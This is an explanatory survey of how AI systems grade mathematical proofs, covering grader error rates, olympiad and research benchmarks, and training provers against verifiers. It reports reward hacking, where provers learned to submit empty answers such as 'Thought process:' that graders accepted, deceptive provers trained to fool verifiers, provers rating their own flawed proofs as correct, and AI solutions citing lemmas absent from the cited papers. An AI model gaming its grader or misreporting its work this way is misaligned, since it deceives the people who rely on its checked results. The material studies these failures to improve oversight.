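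*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about repunits, numbers such as 111 whose digits are all 1. The problem asks for every polynomial that turns repunits into repunits. One of them is 10x + 1, which adds another 1 at the end. An AI model gave the right general formula, then said that there were no other solutions because there are infinitely many repunits. That reason doesn't rule out other solutions, and ruling them out is the difficult half of the problem. A program that compared only final answers would have given this solution full marks.

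In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a language model compared a system's results on ten research problems with the published answers. The paper describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect proofs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree about which of these means accepting an incorrect proof. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so a grader that accepts every proof gets 50%.

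For grades from 0 to 7, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' marks) / (average squared difference if their marks were paired at random)

Suppose an expert marks four solutions 0, 2, 5 and 7, and a model marks them 1, 2, 7 and 7. The squared differences are 1, 0, 4 and 0, which average 1.25. Pairing each of the expert's marks with each of the model's gives 16 pairs, with an average squared difference of 15.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.25/15.5, or about 0.92. Perfect agreement gives 1. A model that gave all four solutions 7 would get 0, because the average squared difference would be the same for the four solutions as for all 16 pairs.

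### When most of the proofs are wrong

How far a user can trust an accepted proof depends on both of the grader's error rates and on the share of proofs that were correct to begin with. Suppose a prover writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. It then accepts 95 correct proofs and 90 incorrect ones, so only about 51% of the accepted proofs are correct.

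| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Incorrect proofs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 185 accepted proofs, or 51%, are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 proofs had been correct, the same grader would have accepted 475 correct proofs and 50 incorrect ones, so 90% of the accepted proofs would be correct. A grader that works well on easy problems can therefore be wrong about nearly half the proofs it accepts on hard ones, where fewer proofs are correct.

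The grader's errors matter more if the prover makes many attempts at each problem and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose the 1,000 proofs are 20 attempts at each of 50 problems, and the prover always succeeds on five problems, which accounts for the 100 correct proofs, and always fails on the other 45. The chance that the grader rejects all 20 wrong proofs of one problem is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it accepts at least one wrong proof for about 40 of the 45. The prover then seems to have solved about 45 problems, but only five of those solutions (11%) are correct.

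This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes on different attempts are independent. If all 20 attempts at a problem share one flaw, the grader may treat them all alike, and the prover would then appear to solve only four or five of the 45. Real cases are probably somewhere in between. In general, the top score goes to the attempt with the best combination of real quality and luck with the grader, and a bigger pool gives more chances for a lucky score. Training a prover against a grader similarly favors proofs that the grader overrates.

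Choosing among attempts is still useful when some of them are correct. Yang and colleagues had 48 attempts at each of 18 contest problems, and their trained grader picked better proofs than the model they started from did. But a high score is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when the proof was chosen for having the highest score among many attempts than when it was the only attempt.

People who choose among attempts can make the same mistake. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at the first ten problems. OpenAI had one model go back and forth with ChatGPT to check its proofs, and for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. The company thought its proof for problem 2 was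 probably correct, then changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

### Olympiad proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, March 2025) tested AI models on the six problems from the 2025 USAMO. Human experts graded the models' attempts, and nearly all the models scored below 5%. Two language models graded the same attempts and inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20.

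Provers have improved a lot since then, and graders have improved too, though less evenly. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues returned to the same six problems. They inserted errors by hand into correct solutions, each meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts graded the 48 solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

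In the Full setting, none of the language models reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education. The best score in the Blind setting was 0.53. The reference solution and marking scheme raised the average by only 0.06, and some smaller models did worse with them because they couldn't follow the reference. Three of the four models with detailed results still marked too generously, by 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7 on average. None of those four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current graders may do better.

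Right-or-wrong verdicts are easier. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on three collections of human-graded olympiad proofs, counting a proof as correct only if it had received full marks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for a small model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between human graders who mark contest proofs right or wrong. But if Gemini were as likely to accept an incorrect proof as to reject a correct one, only 44% of the proofs it accepted from the 1,000 above would be correct.

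Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). But when IMO-GradingBench, one of the three collections, came out, the model graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy, according to Barkallah and colleagues. That is well above chance, since there were four possible grades, but a model's ability to solve a problem is still a poor guide to how well it grades other people's solutions.

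Yang and colleagues trained models to grade proofs. They collected 20,904 proofs and used a label only if five judgments by three language models all agreed. People then checked samples from each type of proof, discarded the types with unreliable labels, and agreed with about 94% of the labels sampled from the rest. The smallest trained grader judged 76.8% of proofs correctly on a separate test of 141 correct and 97 incorrect proofs, up from 71.6% before training.

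That figure doesn't show that the grader still accepted many incorrect proofs after training. The breakdown by type of error implies that training raised the share of incorrect proofs it caught from 44% to about 57%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted stayed at about 90%. The largest of the trained graders scored 82.4% overall.

A grader that does well on one collection of proofs may not do well on another. The Open Proof Corpus is a large set of AI-written proofs that people have marked right or wrong. A grader trained on about 3,000 of them scored 82.0% on the corpus's own test, but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test, where accepting every proof would score 59%.

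### Research proofs

Research problems rarely come with a marking scheme, and the grader may not know the field. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 AI-written proofs with firm expert verdicts from the first round of First Proof. Eleven were valid and ten invalid. Graders had to reject each invalid proof and identify a real flaw in it. This requirement addresses the criticism in *FindTheFlaws* that most tests check only the verdict. The table gives averages over three runs.

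| Grader | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one overall verdict | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

Sun's agent writes out every step in more detail and lists which parts come from the proof itself, which come from outside and which are trivial. It must prove any outside theorem or cite a precise source. Sun emphasizes that this agent accepted none of the ten invalid proofs. That is encouraging, but a grader that accepts 20% of invalid proofs on average would still reject all ten about one time in nine. Reading the proof one sentence at a time did just as well overall, with 18 of 21 correct, so most of the benefit may come from reading slowly.

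Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model's training data included discussions of First Proof, which is a risk with any public test.

The Ramanujan Challenge gives a larger sample. Sorani and colleagues had three of the smaller Claude and GPT models sort 137 proofs into correct, partial and seriously flawed. The graders agreed with the human reviewers 66% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched the reviewers 39% of the time. In 7.1% of all verdicts, a grader marked a proof correct when the reviewers hadn't. Since at most 39% of the proofs were correct, the false acceptance rate was between 7% and 12%, about the same as in the example with 1,000 proofs. The reviewers had read AI-written summaries of the submissions and used an AI tool, so the agreement rate may somewhat overstate the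 graders' accuracy.

Experts don't always agree about research proofs either. In First Proof's second round in June, two or three referees assessed each of 39 AI solutions without knowing which system wrote it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The organizers counted a solution as a pass if it needed at most minor revisions. An error was minor if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. Scientific American reported that some solutions were borderline by this standard. A grader that disagrees with the experts on such a solution isn't clearly wrong.

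### How graders go wrong

Naik and colleagues found two common patterns when graders accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the grader repeats the bad step word for word and approves it. At other times it identifies a gap, fills it in itself, and gives the prover credit. This matters because AI-written proofs often have gaps at the hardest steps. First Proof's referees repeatedly found solutions that covered the routine parts in great detail but claimed that the hardest step followed from "standard arguments". In Yang and colleagues' test, incomplete reasoning was the main flaw in 57% of the incorrect proofs, and their smallest trained grader missed more than 40% of these.

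**Trust in confident wording.** All three of the simpler graders in Sun's test accepted the same invalid proof, which presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking format. A citation can also make a false claim look credible. In First Proof's second round, one solution relied on two lemmas it attributed to published papers. The referees found a counterexample to one of them. Neither lemma seems to be in the cited papers, which a grader can't notice without looking them up.

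**Models' leniency towards their own output.** Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write flawed proofs and then left it out of their tests, because earlier research had found that models tend to approve their own work. They didn't measure this effect. A similar problem arises when developers use one model's grades as the standard for others. *QED-Nano* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro's grades this way in one of its two tests of graders. That test can't reveal mistakes that a grader shares with Gemini. The other test used 438 solutions that people had graded.

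Strict instructions make graders reject good proofs. In Naik and colleagues' tests, a prompt that demanded step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%, possibly because a step that looks wrong in isolation can be fine in context. Many of these objections have some basis. Sun's agent rejected a valid proof because it couldn't establish that a certain group was linear (that its elements can be written as matrices). Specialists in that area take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't require it. A human referee from another field might well have raised the same objection.

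**Marking down unusual proofs.** Graders with a reference solution probably penalize some correct proofs for taking a different approach, but none of these studies measured this effect. It could do harm in research, where unusual proofs are often the most valuable. Some correct entries in the Ramanujan Challenge used quite different ideas from the official solutions, and one, by a person with no higher mathematical education, was simpler than the organizers' solution.

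A grader can be too lenient with some proofs and too strict with others. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges were more lenient than experts on university-level proofs. In Sun's tests, the strict whole-proof grader wrongly rejected a third of the valid proofs and wrongly accepted a fifth of the invalid ones. Telling a grader to be stricter or more lenient mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

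### Remedies with measured benefits

The most obvious remedy is to run the same grader several times and take the most common mark. In Ospanov and colleagues' Full setting, 16 runs raised kappa by only about 5% over a single run. Repetition would help far more if mistakes were independent. In the example with 1,000 proofs, requiring two acceptances would then leave 90 correct proofs and only nine incorrect ones. But a grader often repeats its mistake on the same proof, and Sun's agent gave identical verdicts in all three runs.

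*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that when several graders vote on a proof, requiring a unanimous vote makes acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote rejects fewer correct proofs. It also found that the best cheap models that anyone can download match the leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost, so running many graders needn't be expensive.

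Asking a model different questions about a proof helps more than repeating the same one. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for a good set of prompts. The final grader calls the model 12 times, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones that check, for example, whether the proof uses theorems correctly. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. On a collection that the search hadn't used, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 77% to 92%. A prompt from an earlier stage of the search makes use of the silent repairs by telling the model to repair the proof, and then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

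In Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, the model writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair one of those grades is. An algorithm originally designed for gambling problems chooses which grade to rate next, favouring those that have been rated highly so far or rated only a few times. The table compares MABGrader with the best of the other methods they tried for each model, all in the Full setting.

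| Model | Best other method (kappa) | MABGrader (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Two of these gains are large, but every model remains below the experts' 0.76. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used for most new research.

Graders can also be trained on planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues' TROJAN program has a language model plant errors in a correct solution to lower it to a chosen mark, then criticize and revise the solution until the errors fit that mark. When experts graded 50 of these solutions, 83% of the intended marks were within one point of theirs. Training on such solutions raised a small model's kappa from 0.02 to 0.35 and a larger one's from 0.36 to 0.47. The test solutions also came from TROJAN, so it isn't clear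 how much the training would help with errors that provers make naturally.

Splitting the proof into blocks is the method with the best evidence on long proofs. Barkallah and colleagues first tested it on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to 80 contest problems with every step labeled right or wrong. After eight runs, their method and an ordinary grader both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but theirs raised 28% fewer false alarms. They then tested it on 16 proofs from First Proof's second round, in which referees had found 24 errors. One run of their method found 66% of the errors and one of an ordinary grader found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. The two methods had similar shares of justified objections. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so this test is weak evidence about false rejections.

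Their hardest test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later acknowledged specific mistakes. Block checking again beat the ordinary grader, but even after eight runs the two methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several other objections per paper, some of which may be real errors that nobody has acknowledged yet. These runs used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and larger models did better on a subset of the papers.

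Sorani and colleagues tried checking a proof against its supporting code. One model call summarizes the proof and lists its problems, another does the same for the code, and a third compares the two. For the code, agreement with the human reviewers rose from 54% to 63%, a real improvement because always giving the most common verdict would also have scored 54%. For the written proofs, flawed proofs marked correct fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of the total, but the graders also rejected more good proofs, and overall agreement fell slightly.

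Scoring rules can also reward provers for judging their own proofs accurately. The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, gave negative marks for wrong solutions and zero for no solution. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses one, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's system withheld five of its ten solutions, and three of the five it submitted were correct. The two best systems solved nine and seven of the ten problems.

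First Proof (2026) still used human experts instead of leaving the grading to a language model. Thirty of them met for two days to grade five systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost $36 to run on all ten problems.

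## Training provers and verifiers together

Developers also use graders to train provers, and a grader's mistakes can do more damage in training. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

### What provers learn to exploit

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of a grader's mistakes. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the prover's response matched it. But the prover learned to respond with just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader kept accepting these responses.

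Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses on a range of models. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a lone colon 49% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 29% and 5% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted "Thought process:" only 3.4% and 0.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then took 20,000 AI-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and trained two new graders to reject these openings. The new graders accepted almost no empty responses to the general questions. On another test, though, the larger grader still accepted a lone comma 5% of the time, which could be enough to reward a prover that has no better answer.

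A flaw in the grader does no harm until the prover writes an answer that exploits it. Before training, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often the prover wrote each kind of empty answer and how often the grader accepted it. The product of these two rates correctly predicted which kind the prover would exploit first in all 12 of the main runs where it exploited one. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted it in only six. In two later runs, the grader accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time, but the prover wrote "{" several times as often. In both runs, the prover exploited "{" first, then switched to "Thought process:".

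A grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it resisted exploitation. Of two related graders, the one with 98% accuracy accepted the string "{" on 63% of problems, while the one with 93% accuracy accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, provers exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the other in only one.

No prover exploited its grader on easy problems. GRPO measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is above the group's average. If the grader accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a boost of about 2.5. If it accepts seven of the eight, each gets about 0.35. A trick that fools the grader therefore gets about seven times the boost when every other answer fails as when all but one are accepted. This is worrying for training provers on research mathematics, where the problems are hard.

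Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the empty answers to the prover's earlier training, because their small model hardly ever wrote them unprompted. A prover trained without these examples exploited nothing in 300 training steps. But Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed even though they hadn't added any such examples.

A simple filter can catch empty answers, but fluent wrong answers are harder to catch. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small provers on school arithmetic problems, using graders that couldn't see the correct answers. The table shows what happened to a prover with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) over 150 training steps. Wang measured both shares in the table on problems outside the training set.

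| Grader | Correct answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The same prover didn't clearly improve when Wang rewarded it for truly correct answers either. The graders could therefore be the reason accuracy fell, but not the reason it failed to rise. A prover three times as large gained about five percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, but didn't clearly improve with any grader.

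In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger prover correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted the solution. It was the best grader in the table, but late in training it still accepted about half of all wrong answers.

Developers can slow this down by limiting how training changes the prover. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a prover trained without such limits fooled a small grader with extra brackets and HTML tags, and two such limits prevented the worst of this behavior. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a prover exploited a weaker grader less when a second model criticized the prover's answers. Developers can also retrain the verifier as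 the prover improves.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach. The company collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. A solution that relied on a published result also had to prove that result. This rule would have caught the invented lemmas in First Proof's second round, but it would be impractical for most research papers.

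DeepSeek then trained a language model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and score it. If the mathematicians gave the proof a score of s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0 would earn 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward even when its reasoning is wrong. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that overlooks the real error, invents a gap elsewhere and gives 0.5 gets the full reward. Yang and colleagues had a related problem when they trained graders on right-or-wrong verdicts. A guess is right about half the time, so training sometimes reinforced garbled reasoning that happened to end in the correct verdict. Once garbled text appeared, a grader often broke down within five to ten training steps. They fixed this by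 withholding the reward whenever another model judged the text garbled, but that model didn't check the mathematics.

DeepSeek added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults that the verifier reports are real and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. Its own rating then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

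R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

If the meta-verifier detects that the verifier invented a fault, it can now reduce the verifier's reward to 0 even when the verifier's score is right. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured that quality, so part of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

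The verifier's score could have been the prover's entire reward. But DeepSeek found that a prover asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It therefore paid the prover for its self-assessment as well:

R = R_format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta]

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's reasons. The table gives examples, assuming the right layout and a meta-verifier rating of 1.

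| Verifier's score | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover with a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 for rating it 0 and nothing for rating it perfect, and it can get more by repairing the proof first. However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which isn't quite the same as honesty. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, the prover gets 1 for rating the proof perfect and only 0.76 for correctly rating it 0.

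As the prover gets better, its remaining errors get harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. To label each new proof, DeepSeek ran the verifier on it many times and had the meta-verifier check every report of a fault several times. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof got a score of 1. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

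Repeated readings don't catch a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. Proofs with that flaw get the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't give a figure.

The finished model writes and checks proofs. For each contest problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the criticisms, until one passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. The experts who marked its work judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

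### What later systems kept and dropped

Several later systems copied the search procedure. One of them, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), has 30 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. Another model of that smaller size, described in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2.

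*QED-Nano* trains a 4-billion-parameter prover without training a verifier. The prover first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each training problem. One scheme gave one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. An ordinary 20-billion-parameter model used these schemes to grade the prover's work during training. The prover scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and 57% when it could work much longer on each problem. A marking scheme helps a weak grader a lot, but whoever writes it must already know how to solve the problem. QED-Nano also benefited indirectly from a trained verifier, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained with one.

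The closest successor is NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Its training mostly followed DeepSeek's reward formula but dropped the reward for self-assessment. The system uses three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model. Two of them check each proof eight times apiece, and the system accepts the proof only if all 16 verdicts are perfect. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Evidently, a prover doesn't need to be rewarded for judging its own work if separate verifiers criticize its drafts.

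The system's own verifiers had estimated its score at about 32. They gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave only one point each. A separate jury of models made the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. If so, more votes from similar models won't remove it.

### Scoring individual steps

DeepSeekMath-V2 and QED-Nano give the prover one reward for a whole proof. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step. In the problem about the pictures, it would mark the steps that found 8 and 28 as correct and only the final sum as wrong, so training could correct that specific mistake. Lightman and colleagues used this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people label individual steps, which is expensive.

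In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each AI-written proof to the end and distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones. Labelling only up to the first error takes less effort, but they found that it works badly for these proofs, because a trivial slip often comes before the error that ruins the argument.

Kong and colleagues then trained a verifier on about 2,000 of these expert analyses, using a meta-verifier to reward it for agreeing with the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. Most of the difficult proofs were wrong, which could have taught the verifier to reject everything, so they added about 1,200 repaired proofs. The finished verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. In their tests of other models, the average success rate on invalid proofs fell by 12 percentage points when the models had to give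 the right reasons for rejecting them, which suggests that rewarding verdicts alone would have been a mistake.

The verifiers in these newer systems write a report on the whole proof. Because the report includes the locations of faults, it keeps much of the benefit of step-level scoring. It can also cover errors that are visible only by comparing two distant steps.

### Prover-verifier games

Researchers were training provers and verifiers against each other well before DeepSeekMath-V2. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the idea from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak but trusted verifier. In their game, the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to make it answer "yes" whether or not that is correct.

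In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier answered "no". Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

Whether the game ends well depends on who chooses a strategy first. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change. Anil and colleagues worked out the equilibria for different orders of play:

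- **The verifier chooses first, before seeing the question.** It needs a rule that still works after the prover has looked for the best way to beat it. Every equilibrium is sound and complete, provided that such a rule exists.
- **The prover chooses first.** The verifier will use any information it gets to answer correctly, including when the answer is "no". The prover therefore does best by giving nothing away.
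- **Both choose at once, before seeing the question.** The good rules are equilibria, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.
- **The verifier sees the question before choosing.** It can adopt the rule "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that question, and it learns nothing about checking.

These results describe the game's possible equilibria, and don't guarantee that training a real neural network will reach one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts such games with Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the prover about each answer. That verifier must be sound against every possible prover, but someone has to know how to write it.

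### Legibility and its cost

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used the game to make a model's solutions easier for people to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

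They then trained one model to play two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the deceptive prover tries to write wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier was a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it. Each round of training had two stages:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
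2. A fresh copy of the prover practised both roles against that verifier. A solution that the verifier found less convincing than average got −1. A more convincing one earned its margin above the average if it suited the prover's role, and lost the same amount if it didn't.

Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above the average. The helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and the deceptive prover gets the reverse. Kirchner and colleagues checked solutions by comparing their final answers with known ones, so the method needs problems with known answers.

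Over the rounds, the deceptive prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and its solutions stayed readable. The verifier's size mattered a lot. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover produced strange, repetitive text. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

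To find out whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who again had 45 seconds per solution. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end they did about as well as with the original model's solutions, even though the helpful prover solved far more problems than that model.

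The improvement came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the prover into two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. As in Kirchner and colleagues' game, a deceptive version of the translator produces arguments for wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, the ordinary translator loses reward for making the answer convincing, so training discourages it from hiding the mistake.

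| Model | Accuracy on school arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison probably exaggerates the tax, because the single prover couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They also used small, old models. Their approach does remove one source of the tax, since a model no longer has to think in the same words that it uses to convince the verifier. But they didn't test the translations on people, so they didn't show that people can follow them.

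### Can people check what a weak model can check?

Training for legibility depends on the assumption that if a weak model can check an argument, a person can too. Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment is evidence for this, because people found the solutions easier to judge as training went on, even though the verifier had never learned from people's judgments of them. In a smaller pilot study, wrong solutions that were better at fooling the verifier also fooled people more often. But the ten judges in that study saw solutions from the earliest rounds first, over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

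One variant in the same project had no deceptive role, only a single prover that tried to convince the verifier. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, but people didn't judge the solutions significantly better. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that a sounder verifier doesn't automatically make arguments more legible.

A verifier can also learn to identify which prover wrote a solution instead of judging whether the solution is correct. In the early rounds, the helpful and deceptive provers wrote so differently that a tiny model could tell them apart almost perfectly. The verifier could then do well by relying on style, which doesn't help a person check the mathematics. This difference had largely disappeared by the last round of the main experiment, but it persisted with another reward formula.

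Weak models and people have different weaknesses too. A weak model may accept a colon as the solution to a problem, or 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28, which no attentive person would. But a model can read a 50-page argument in full, while a person with 45 seconds can't. Wide agreement among models isn't a sufficient check either, since the official IMO graders saw faults that two groups of models had underrated.

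The assumption therefore seems reasonable for short arguments in a familiar style, but unproven for the long, unfamiliar ones where people most need help. School arithmetic is an especially easy test because many of the judges could have solved the problems themselves. A harder test would use problems the judges can't solve and include wrong solutions from a prover trained to deceive people rather than to deceive a small model.

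## Questioning an argument instead of reading all of it

A reader who checks only a few random steps of a long argument will probably miss a single error. An interactive proof can be much more reliable with less reading. The verifier asks the prover a series of questions, each chosen partly at random so that the prover can't prepare for it. Under the right rules, a prover who starts with a false claim almost always has to defend it with another false claim, and then another, until one is simple enough for the verifier to check directly. Prover-verifier games use the same idea, but the verifier learns its own way of checking, whereas in an interactive proof people write the rules and can prove that they work.

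### Checking a sum without adding it up

The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. A verifier uses it to check the total that a formula gives over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3

Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the total is 16. The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo 101, replacing every number with its remainder after division by 101.

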